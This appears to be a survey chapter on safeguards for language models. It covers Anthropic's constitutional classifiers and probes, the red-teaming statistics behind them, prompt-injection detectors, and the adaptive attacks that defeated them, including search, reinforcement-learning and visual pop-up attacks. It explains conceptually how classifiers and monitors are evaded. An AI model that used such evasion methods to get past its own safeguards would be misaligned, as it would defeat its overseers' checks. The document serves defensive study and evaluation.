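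In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, rather than every jailbreak, for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They define universal jailbreaks as prompting strategies that reliably get detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field. Someone without expertise would need help with many steps to make such a weapon and could not tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so Sharma and colleagues think an attack that works only occasionally adds much less to the danger.

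### Training on written rules

The developer starts by writing a constitution, a plain-language list of what the classifier should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked content includes obtaining and purifying restricted chemicals, while the allowed content includes high-school chemistry, common medicines and the properties of household chemicals. Sharma and colleagues consider the list of allowed content essential for limiting false alarms.

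Language models then write training examples from these rules:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which has no training in refusing requests, writes questions covering the whole constitution, followed by harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. The developer varies the examples without changing their meaning, by translating them, rephrasing them and combining them with known jailbreak techniques.
3. The helpful-only model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and invents new ones, some of which extend over several turns of conversation.
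4. The developer adds ordinary harmless questions and answers collected from contractors.

The variations and invented attacks address a weakness of the early image detectors, which tended to recognise only the attacks in their training data. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, classifiers generally caught more attacks when they were larger or were trained on more data or more kinds of variation. If a new threat appears, the developer can edit the constitution and generate new examples.

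The 2025 system has two classifiers, both of them fine-tuned language models. The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier has a harder job, because users see an answer while the model is still writing it. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold. If $y$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and $p_t$ is the estimate after $t$ of the answer's $T$ tokens, training minimises

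$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(y,p_t)+\lambda\,L_{\text{text}},$$

where $\ell$ penalises wrong estimates. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the classifier good at predicting text. As training goes on, the developers gradually replace $p_t$ with the highest estimate so far. This matches how the classifier works in service, where one high estimate ends the answer and later low ones cannot bring it back.

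### The first tests

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by red teaming, in which people attack a system on the developer's behalf. They invited 405 participants, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. They estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). A language model graded each answer against a list of key points, and an answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the score of an unguarded model's answer.

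None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as it stood.

Sharma and colleagues trained an improved version that refused far less, using smaller classifiers and a longer list of allowed content. In tests with automated attacks about chemical weapons, the attacks' success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to under 5% with them. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

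The red teaming and the low refusal rate reported in the paper's abstract come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, but the version with few refusals was tested in a static evaluation, without adaptive attackers. That evaluation was better than most because it included techniques absent from the training data and some attacks designed for guarded models.

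Participants who did well against the prototype mostly rephrased questions to look harmless or drew out very long answers, which scored points for their length. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the scoring was easier to exploit than the classifiers. That is fair for the long answers, but a rephrased question that gets half of the forbidden detail has also got past the classifiers.

They also used a simple model to estimate how much partial success helps an attacker. It treats a weapons project as a series of steps and gives the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each one, because the best participant got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. With ten independent steps, the chance of ten detailed answers is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. The red teaming suggests that the steps may not be equally hard, since the easiest question was jailbroken in more than 30 reports and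 the hardest in four. An attacker may also need the model for only a few steps.

Sharma and colleagues traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a programming error that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a later summary of the redesign, reports that a bug bounty on the first-generation system did find one universal jailbreak.

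### Reading the question and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed. Attackers could scatter the parts of a harmful request through harmless material, so that the guarded model pieced the request together but the input classifier missed it. They could also have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to an output classifier that had not seen the question. The 2024 proposal for AI firewalls had raised a similar worry, that a strong model might understand a disguised request that its weaker filter could not.

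Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks the answer alongside it as the model writes. This makes disguises that depend on the question easier to recognise. Scattered requests also become easier to detect once the model starts to answer, because it often reassembles the pieces in ways that resemble the codes the classifier has learned to block. The existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges, so the change needed no new training method. But a larger model now had to read every answer, so the system used 50% more compute than the old pair.

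### A cascade to save computing

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a compute-intensive classifier on all of them is wasteful. In a two-stage cascade, a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier, which decides whether to block them. The first stage can raise many false alarms without users noticing, because the second stage clears most of them.

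Cunningham and colleagues built the first stage from a model about a third as expensive as the second, which received roughly 10% of traffic. If running the second classifier on everything costs 1, the cascade costs

$$\tfrac{1}{3}+0.10\times 1\approx 0.43.$$

The first stage accounts for 77% of that sum. With newer models and more efficient software, the whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Any further large saving had to come from reducing the compute used by the first stage.

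OpenAI has also used a two-stage filter. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first checks whether the topic is, for example, biology. Anthropic's first stage instead tries to recognise jailbreak attempts.

### The linear probe

The guarded model has already done much of the work of understanding a conversation. For each token it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, which it normally discards after use. A linear probe reads them and makes a prediction. If $h_t$ is the list of activations from all layers at token $t$, the probe computes a score and a probability of harm,

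$$z_t=w^\top h_t+b,\qquad p_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}},$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. A score of zero means a probability of one half.

The probe needs very little computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

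A single odd token can produce a high score by accident, so during training the probe averages its last 16 scores:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}z_{t-k}.$$

Suppose the probe used a shorter window, averaging only four scores, and flagged any average above zero. The scores −4, −4, 6 and −4 average −1.5, so the one high score does not trigger a flag. The scores 3, 5, 4 and 4 average 4, which does trigger one. In deployment, the system uses a running average that gives older scores gradually less weight, because this requires storing only one number.

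The training labels cause another difficulty, because they apply to whole exchanges. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless sentences before one of them turns to weapons. An ordinary loss would count those sentences as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and so push the probe towards a probability of one half. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token by

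$$\omega_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}.$$

A token with an average score of 2 then counts about 400 times as much as one with −4. The probe gets almost no penalty for giving low scores to the harmless opening of a conversation that later turns harmful. In an exchange that stays harmless, a high score anywhere gets most of the weight and is penalised heavily, which is appropriate because one false flag would cut off the answer. The probe worked best with both the averaging and the weighting.

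On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, about 1.4% of attacks got past the best probe. The probe beat the cascade's lightweight first-stage classifier and nearly matched the second-stage one, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the probe with the second-stage classifier worked better than using either alone, and each often caught attacks that the other missed. The test was static, and Cunningham and colleagues used the test data itself to choose how much weight to give each score. That choice probably mattered little, since equal weights did almost as well.

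The final system runs the probe on everything. When the probe's score is high enough, the second-stage classifier reads the exchange too, and the decision depends on

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Because the probe uses almost no compute and escalates only about 5.5% of traffic, the sum falls from 0.43 for the cascade to about 0.055. This agrees with the eightfold reduction Cunningham and colleagues report.

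Anthropic also argues that a probe is harder to fool than an outside classifier, because attackers can manipulate what a model writes more easily than its internal activity. Carlini and Wagner did break an image detector that read a network's inner layers, but their attacker knew its parameters. Claude's attackers don't have the weights and can't compute the same gradients, so some of the probe's protection probably comes from keeping the weights secret.

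### What the red teaming shows

Anthropic paid people to attack each version of the system, with eight forbidden questions instead of ten. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The last two columns below, calculated from their counts, give the number of vulnerabilities to expect if each new system were exactly as weak as the old one and the probability, in that case, of finding no more than the red teamers did.

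| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Expected at the old rate | Probability of so few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | – | – |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 4.2 | 21% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 10.6 | 5% |
| Probe with second-stage classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.7 | 12% |

For the exchange classifier, the old rate of 13 in 695,000 predicts about 4.2 vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. If they turn up independently, the probability of two or fewer is

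$$e^{-4.2}\left(1+4.2+\frac{4.2^2}{2}\right)\approx 0.21.$$

An exchange classifier no better than the old system would therefore have done this well about one time in five. That calculation treats the old rate as exactly known, but the rate is based on only 13 cases, and allowing for this raises the figure to about one in four. The evidence is weaker still because the queries aren't independent, since one person may send thousands while working on a single idea.

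The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 18.6 expected at the old rate. A difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in twenty, even allowing for uncertainty in the old rate. This is fair evidence that the redesign as a whole helped, but there is very little evidence for ranking the new systems. Cunningham and colleagues describe the final one as the most robust they tested, though a system only as good as the cascade would still have had one vulnerability or none about half the time.

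The four systems did not all guard the same Claude model, and the tests also changed. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced half of the questions, gave participants sample questions with their scoring lists, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have helped the attackers, but Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting partial successes.

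Universal jailbreaks are even rarer. Four of the old system's 13 vulnerabilities were universal, meaning they got answers to all eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give. They took 27 hours to find on average. The exchange classifier had one, which took 100 hours. Red teamers found none in the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. At the old system's rate, 198,000 queries would yield 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, and none about a third of the time.

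Participants in a bounty programme are not the strongest attackers either. None of them found a jailbreak that got past the cascade and drew fully detailed answers to every question. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### False alarms and computing costs

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the final system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or 500 in every million. If ten exchanges in a million were attacks and the system caught them all, the other 490 flags would be false alarms, so at most 2% of flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, at least 250 exchanges in a million would have to be attacks.

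A flag is therefore enough to justify blocking one answer, but it is weak evidence against the user. A developer who wants to suspend an account needs more evidence, such as a pattern across many queries. The cascade also prevents most false alarms from stopping an exchange. Of the same million exchanges, the probe would send about 55,000 to the second stage, which would let about 54,500 continue.

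Cunningham and colleagues compared the systems' costs and refusals on real traffic:

| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe with second-stage classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain from the redesign is efficiency. The final system uses less than a fortieth as much computing as the exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4.

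The final system refused 0.05% of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured with their own version of the old design. It refused slightly more than the two designs before it. Anthropic advertises a larger drop of 87%, but this uses the 0.38% refusal rate from the 2025 paper, which was measured with a different set of rules on a sample of 5,000 conversations.

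### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

Attacks that get past a classifier may also make the model's answers worse, because decoding a disguised question and disguising the answer is harder than replying normally. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks with Claude Opus 4, its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. This might give developers some reassurance, since bad answers are of little use to someone building a weapon.

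Jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, which limits their use to attackers, but this effect is shrinking as models improve. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models on five sets of science questions, most of them in biology. They asked each question in ten ways and kept the one that scored best, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning effort at maximum, lost 7.7%. More capable models are better at reading disguised text, so they have more of their ability left for the question.

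Jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that require reasoning than on questions of recall. The average loss across all models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a test that mostly asks for biological facts. In a preliminary experiment, a smaller set of jailbreaks reduced Opus 4.6's performance on an agentic task by 40%, which suggests that jailbreaks may still greatly impair performance on long projects. All the multiple-choice questions were harmless, and Zhu, Wang and colleagues assume that the losses would be similar for harmful ones.

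Anthropic's current classifiers block most of the 28 jailbreaks, so it matters little how much of a model's ability those jailbreaks preserve. However, automated black-box attacks evaded the deployed classifiers on 92% to 100% of harmful test prompts, depending on the model, with less than 5% loss of ability. The lack of a universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours of red teaming therefore did not mean that such attacks were impossible. Zhu, Wang and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks reducing a model's ability when arguing that the model is safe to release.

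### Safeguards on the models of 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic released a much more capable model in two forms, which its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had classifiers for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 had some of these safeguards lifted and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic blocked far more than before, but each block disrupted users less because a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the requests to Fable 5 that a classifier flagged.

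With this fallback, a person whose harmless question triggers the classifier still gets an answer, so the developer can lower the threshold, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer attacks. Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. Sessions and single exchanges are different units, but even 1% of sessions would mean many more interruptions than the 0.05% of exchanges reported for the system that guarded Sonnet 4.5.

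The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, took only a few hours to find a jailbreak that got past the broader safeguards for single questions about discovering and exploiting software flaws, SC World reported. After about two days, the institute had extended the jailbreak to harmful multi-step actions, though it did not complete any long malicious task. It cautioned that because it had worked in a short period with methods new to this kind of test, these times do not measure how robust the safeguards are compared with others.

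Another jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls. Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure is for a technique Anthropic already knew about, not for variations designed to beat the classifier.

To leave a margin of safety, Fable 5 at first blocked almost all biology questions, including many that were almost certainly harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) describes how the company rewrote the constitution to specify harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework now mostly reach Fable 5, while virology, toxicology and molecular design questions still go to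 a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic confirmed that the new classifier still generally triggers on dangerous content but did not report how often it misses such content.

The most detailed account of a current system is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September. Its cybersecurity safeguard has the same two stages as the system from January. Like OpenAI's topic filter, a probe escalates any traffic that seems related to cybersecurity, and a language-model classifier then helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic trained the classifier on harmful exchanges altered to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and repeatedly added new attacks from automated red teaming. It gave extra weight to long tasks carried out by agents.

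The classifiers triggered throughout Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1's hacking ability, so Opus 4.8 answered in its place and the score was almost the same as Opus 4.8 would have got. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for flaws in source code, which helps programmers protect their own software, but not in compiled programs, where the same skill is more useful to attackers. Its classifiers interrupt defensive work less often than Fable 5's did. They still interrupt it more often than Opus 5's do, because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, the more capable model.

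The safeguards were also tested against attackers who could adapt. In Anthropic's test, a helpful-only model had 400 calls to attack the guarded model. It could tell when it had been blocked and return to an earlier point to try something else. Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and did not get a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, it did produce a complete working attack by splitting the work into requests that the rules allow and getting the critical steps from a weaker model. Gray Swan, another company, used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and obtained useful information on two of the dual-use ones.

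Anthropic concludes that jailbreaking these safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible". It has found no "critical" jailbreak, a grade that depends on how much an attack adds to the attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could obtain it. This is a less demanding standard than finding no universal jailbreak, because an attack that works on every task may still fall short of "critical" if it is hard to discover or gives the attacker little new ability.

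The current models, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), are again two forms of one model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2. For those organisations, protection against misuse depends more on Anthropic's checks of who they are.

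## Filters against instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Anthropic's classifiers can look for forbidden content, because instructions for making a chemical weapon are unacceptable whoever asks for them. A prompt injection need not contain anything forbidden. Suppose an email asks its reader to forward an invoice to a certain address. Forwarding it may be part of the job if the user told an AI agent to deal with the day's invoices, but the same request is an attack if the user only wanted a summary of the inbox and the address belongs to a criminal. A filter that sees only the email cannot distinguish between these cases. The documentation for Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, an early injection filter, notes that whether an input is malicious can depend on how the application uses it.

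*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) compares prompt injections with adversarial examples. An adversarial example makes the model do its task badly, for instance by labelling a spam message as harmless. A prompt injection usually makes the model do a different task. Defenders can look for that change of task, a sign that the designers of image detectors never had. The sign is absent when the injected task is the same as the assigned one, and Liu and colleagues found their own detector less effective in that case.

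### Small classifiers trained on known attacks

The filter that needs the least computing power is a small language model that labels each piece of incoming text as safe or unsafe. Meta's PromptGuard, PIGuard and a detector from the security company Protect AI all work this way. Their developers further trained models from the BERT family, an older and much smaller kind of language model, on harmless text mixed with known attacks. Google sells a similar service, Model Armor, but has not published its design.

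PromptGuard 2 comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters, and the smaller one takes about 19 milliseconds per check. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the larger version catches 97.5% of attacks when set to flag 1% of harmless inputs. The first PromptGuard caught 21.2% at the same false-alarm rate. When Liu and colleagues ran the first PromptGuard on clean data from seven ordinary tasks, such as correcting grammar, it flagged between 60% and 100% of the inputs.

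The newer version's accuracy depends heavily on the test. Mozilla.ai's page *Prompt Guard* reports that this version caught 97% of the attacks in one collection but got an F1 score of only 0.24 on another. The F1 score reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, and a perfect detector would get 1.

Even a 1% false positive rate can be a burden for an agent, which may read dozens of documents for a single task. If an agent reads 50 harmless documents and the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is

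$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 39\%.$$

Meta argues that such filters still have some value because less motivated attackers tend to reuse familiar phrases, which are easy to detect. A more capable attacker has to find text that gets past both the filter and the model.

### Comparing the agent's actions with the user's request

A filter that also has access to the user's request has a better chance of recognising an injection. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) combined PromptGuard 2 with two other components. AlignmentCheck uses a language model to compare the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's stated goal, and CodeShield scans agent-written code for security flaws.

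Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* gives the example of an agent planning a five-day beach trip for under $2,000. The agent reads travel websites and can fetch booking data from outside addresses. An attacker who controls one of those sites might try to make the agent send private data to an outside address. Because this agent normally fetches data, the action alone may not look suspicious, but AlignmentCheck can assess whether it helps to plan the trip.

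In the original tests, AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks with 2.5% false positives, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Cybersecurity for Agents*. LlamaFirewall reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.7% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, travel bookings and workplace chat, and some of the material they read contains injections. AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the defence would work against an attacker who knows that AlignmentCheck is there. The checker is also a language model, and it reads reasoning that the attacker's text may have influenced. Although Meta uses LlamaFirewall in its own products, Chennabasappa and colleagues describe AlignmentCheck as "still experimental".

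### Tests that rely on a secret

Another approach makes use of the very weakness that attackers exploit. In known-answer detection, the defender gives a separate model a random key and tells it to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows. That text is the data under suspicion. If the model fails to repeat the key, something in the data has probably distracted it. With $k$ for the key, $s_d$ for the instruction to repeat it and $g$ for the detecting model, the defender rejects data $x$ when

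$$k \notin g(s_d \,\|\, x),$$

where $\|$ means that one text follows the other.

An ordinary model may miss an injection in this test by ignoring it and repeating the key. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the detecting model to be more easily distracted. Their system, Data Sentinel, alternates between two steps. First, an optimiser searches for injections that take over the main model while the detector still repeats the key. Then training changes the detector so that those injections distract it, but it still repeats the key when the data is clean.

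On 35,700 contaminated inputs from nine attacks, Data Sentinel missed at most 7% in any setting and flagged no more than 1% of clean inputs. The best earlier version of the test missed up to 21% and flagged up to 10% of clean inputs. Training took about three hours on one graphics processor, and each check took 1.6 seconds, while the main model took 15.3 seconds to answer. Liu and colleagues followed Kerckhoffs's principle and assumed an attacker who knows everything except the key.

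MELON, a defence for agents, runs the agent twice, first with the user's request and then with a neutral request to summarise the material the agent has collected. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, such as sending the same email, the user's request cannot have caused it, so MELON flags the material as containing an injection. It misses any injection that triggers the action only in the first run.

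### Attacks adapted to each defence

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, ten meant to stop prompt injection and two meant to stop jailbreaks. Six of these were Data Sentinel, MELON and the four detectors. Another three, Circuit Breakers, MetaSecAlign and StruQ, train the model itself. The other three, Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO, only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material.

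All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores them, keeps the best and uses the results to propose new ones. Nasr and colleagues used four versions:

- **Gradients.** An algorithm uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to replace. They used this only against RPO.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacking model gets five tries per session, sees the result and score of each, and trains on the outcomes of 32 sessions. It also receives the part of the defence's paper that explains the method.
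- **Search.** A language model rewrites earlier attempts, eight at a time, for up to 800 queries. It sees the defended system's output and a score from 1 to 10 that another model assigns. Against detectors, it also sees whether the text raised an alarm and how confident the detector was.
- **People.** More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

The search attack gave these results on AgentDojo, mostly with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent:

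| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds (GPT-5 Mini) | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
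| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The attack rates come from 80 test cases, so differences of a few points mean little. The adaptive attack succeeded at least 71% of the time on Gemini, whichever defence was used. Testing GPT-5 Mini only with AgentDojo's own fixed attack would have made it look secure, because that attack never worked, even without a defence. The adaptive attack succeeded against it three times in four.

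PromptGuard did worse than its advertised performance would suggest. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, a page from Groq, which hosts the filter, says that the filter prevents 81.2% of attacks with little loss of usefulness. In the table, PromptGuard lowered the success rate of even the fixed attack only from 30% to 26%. The choice of threshold may explain part of the gap. PromptGuard let the agent complete almost as many tasks as before, whereas PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its limited robustness at an acceptable false alarm rate.

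Many of the texts that got past the detectors made no obvious attempt to override the user, and a detector that flagged them would also flag a lot of ordinary business text.

Data Sentinel fell to reinforcement learning. The attacker tried to minimise

$$L_{\text{task}}+1.5\,L_{\text{key}},$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is low when the main model does the injected task and $L_{\text{key}}$ is low when the detector repeats its key. This is the combined loss that broke the image detectors, with a weight of 1.5. An attacker with a copy of the detector, which Liu and colleagues had allowed for, could estimate the second term using a made-up key. Nasr and colleagues took two tasks from the original tests, judging sentiment and detecting spam, and made the model do one when its instructions called for the other. It did the injected task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as without a defence, and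 the detector never stopped the attack. Data Sentinel's designers had claimed protection whenever the two tasks differ, so this attack was within the scope of their claim.

Keeping MELON's workings secret did not help much. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it works.

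Attacks also succeeded on every StruQ case tested, and 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, compared with the 2% originally reported. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, because the attacking model had sometimes learned to exploit the scoring instead of beating the defence.

### The human contest

Most of the contest's 40 challenges came in pairs that shared a task, one with a defence and one without. Participants wrote the text the agent would read, watched its reasoning and actions, then tried again. Shorter successful texts earned more points, which encouraged people to keep improving them. Nobody told the participants that a defence might be present, but they still beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

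On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two had lower success rates than the search attack.

MELON made the contest harder. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without it and 0.4% with it. For PromptGuard, success rates were higher with the filter than without it on five of the six models. This difference probably comes from who attempted each challenge and how hard they tried, since the filter is unlikely to have helped attackers.

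### Was the attacker too strong?

Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether the defences work, not how much effort it takes to break them. They gave the attacker ample computing power and knowledge of the design, so that a good result would reflect a strong defence rather than a weak test. Real attackers may have fewer advantages. Someone who plants text on a web page normally cannot see a detector's confidence score, and may never learn what the agent did.

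When the search attack succeeded, it usually needed few queries, with the median ranging from 13 to 110 depending on the model and defence. The human participants had no detector scores and didn't know about the defences, although they could watch the agent and retry. Detector scores are also easy to get, since anyone can download PromptGuard or Protect AI's detector and test texts against it in private.

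The objection is right about how to read the percentages. A 94% success rate against PromptGuard means that an attacker who can test and revise a text will usually find one that works, not that 94% of malicious emails will work. Nasr and colleagues themselves think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attacks.

### Pop-ups aimed at web agents

Many newer agents view web pages as screenshots and click on them as a person would. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tests defences for these agents. Its benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, puts a pop-up on copies of ten real websites. The pop-up looks like an ordinary notice, such as a request to sign in, but its button leads to a download or to a page the attacker controls. The destination is in the page's code but not in the screenshot.

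They combined the ten sites with six pop-ups and three harmful outcomes: downloading a file, entering login details and granting a permission. That makes 180 pages for each of two kinds of agent. A computer-use agent sees only a screenshot of the page, while a browser agent also gets a list of its buttons and links. Both agents used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. The benchmark records whether the agent reaches the attacker's page, interacts with it and completes the harmful action. For defences that raise alarms, the action counts only if it happens before the first alarm.

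The adaptive attacker has a description of the defence but not its weights, and gets up to ten tries per page to change the pop-up's wording and appearance. Averaged over all the defences, the agent completed the harmful action in 92% of runs, for both kinds of agent. These are some of the individual results:

| Defence | Browser agent: fixed page | Browser agent: adapted page | Computer-use agent: fixed page | Computer-use agent: adapted page |
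|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| WARD-2B | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

Adaptation explains less of the high average than the benchmark's name suggests. Most defences, including the detector WARD, already failed on the fixed pages. Several of them had stopped nearly all attacks in an older benchmark whose pop-ups openly stated the harmful request, so hiding the purpose was enough to defeat them.

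Adapting the attacks made the most difference against the defences that had worked. SnapGuard, which examines screenshots and seemed to be the best of these defences, raised nearly all its alarms through a check of image complexity. Plain borders in the browser agent's screenshots triggered that check. Similarly, one of the early image detectors had succeeded because of the black borders of MNIST digits.

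DeAction checks each proposed action against the user's task, much as AlignmentCheck does. It gave the browser agent the best protection against adapted pages, but the attack still succeeded in 74% of runs. It raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages. Zhang and colleagues replaced DeAction's original checking model with Qwen3-VL-8B, so a stronger checker might do better.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained WARD on the attack pages. The attacks' success rate on the fixed set of pages fell to zero, but the new version flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups shown to the computer-use agent and 77% of those shown to the browser agent, up from 1% for both. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. They report no adaptive attack on the retrained detector.

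An attacker who cannot practise on the target can practise on a substitute, as with image classifiers. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues took pages that had worked against the Qwen agent and showed them, unchanged, to agents built on two other models with the same defences. The attacks succeeded in 84% to 95% of runs.

### Limiting what an injected agent can do

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that filters are the wrong tool. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) compares them with defences against SQL injection, where a method that failed 1% of the time would be useless because attackers would find the cases it missed. The alternative is to design the agent so that an injection can do little harm even if nobody notices it.

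In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent into two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design. For example, a user might ask the agent to send Anna a report and say that her address is in the latest email. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and an injection in the email could make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model would then send the report to the attacker, even though it never read the injection.

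DeepMind's system, CaMeL, closes this gap by keeping track of where each piece of data came from:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, extracts the address, fetches the report and sends it.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. When it needs information from untrusted text, it asks the quarantined model, which must answer in a fixed format, such as an email address.
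3. The interpreter attaches labels to every value, recording its sources and who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. It then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user.

If the program computes a value $v$ from the values $u_1,\dots,u_n$, its sources are

$$S(v)=S(u_1)\cup\dots\cup S(u_n).$$

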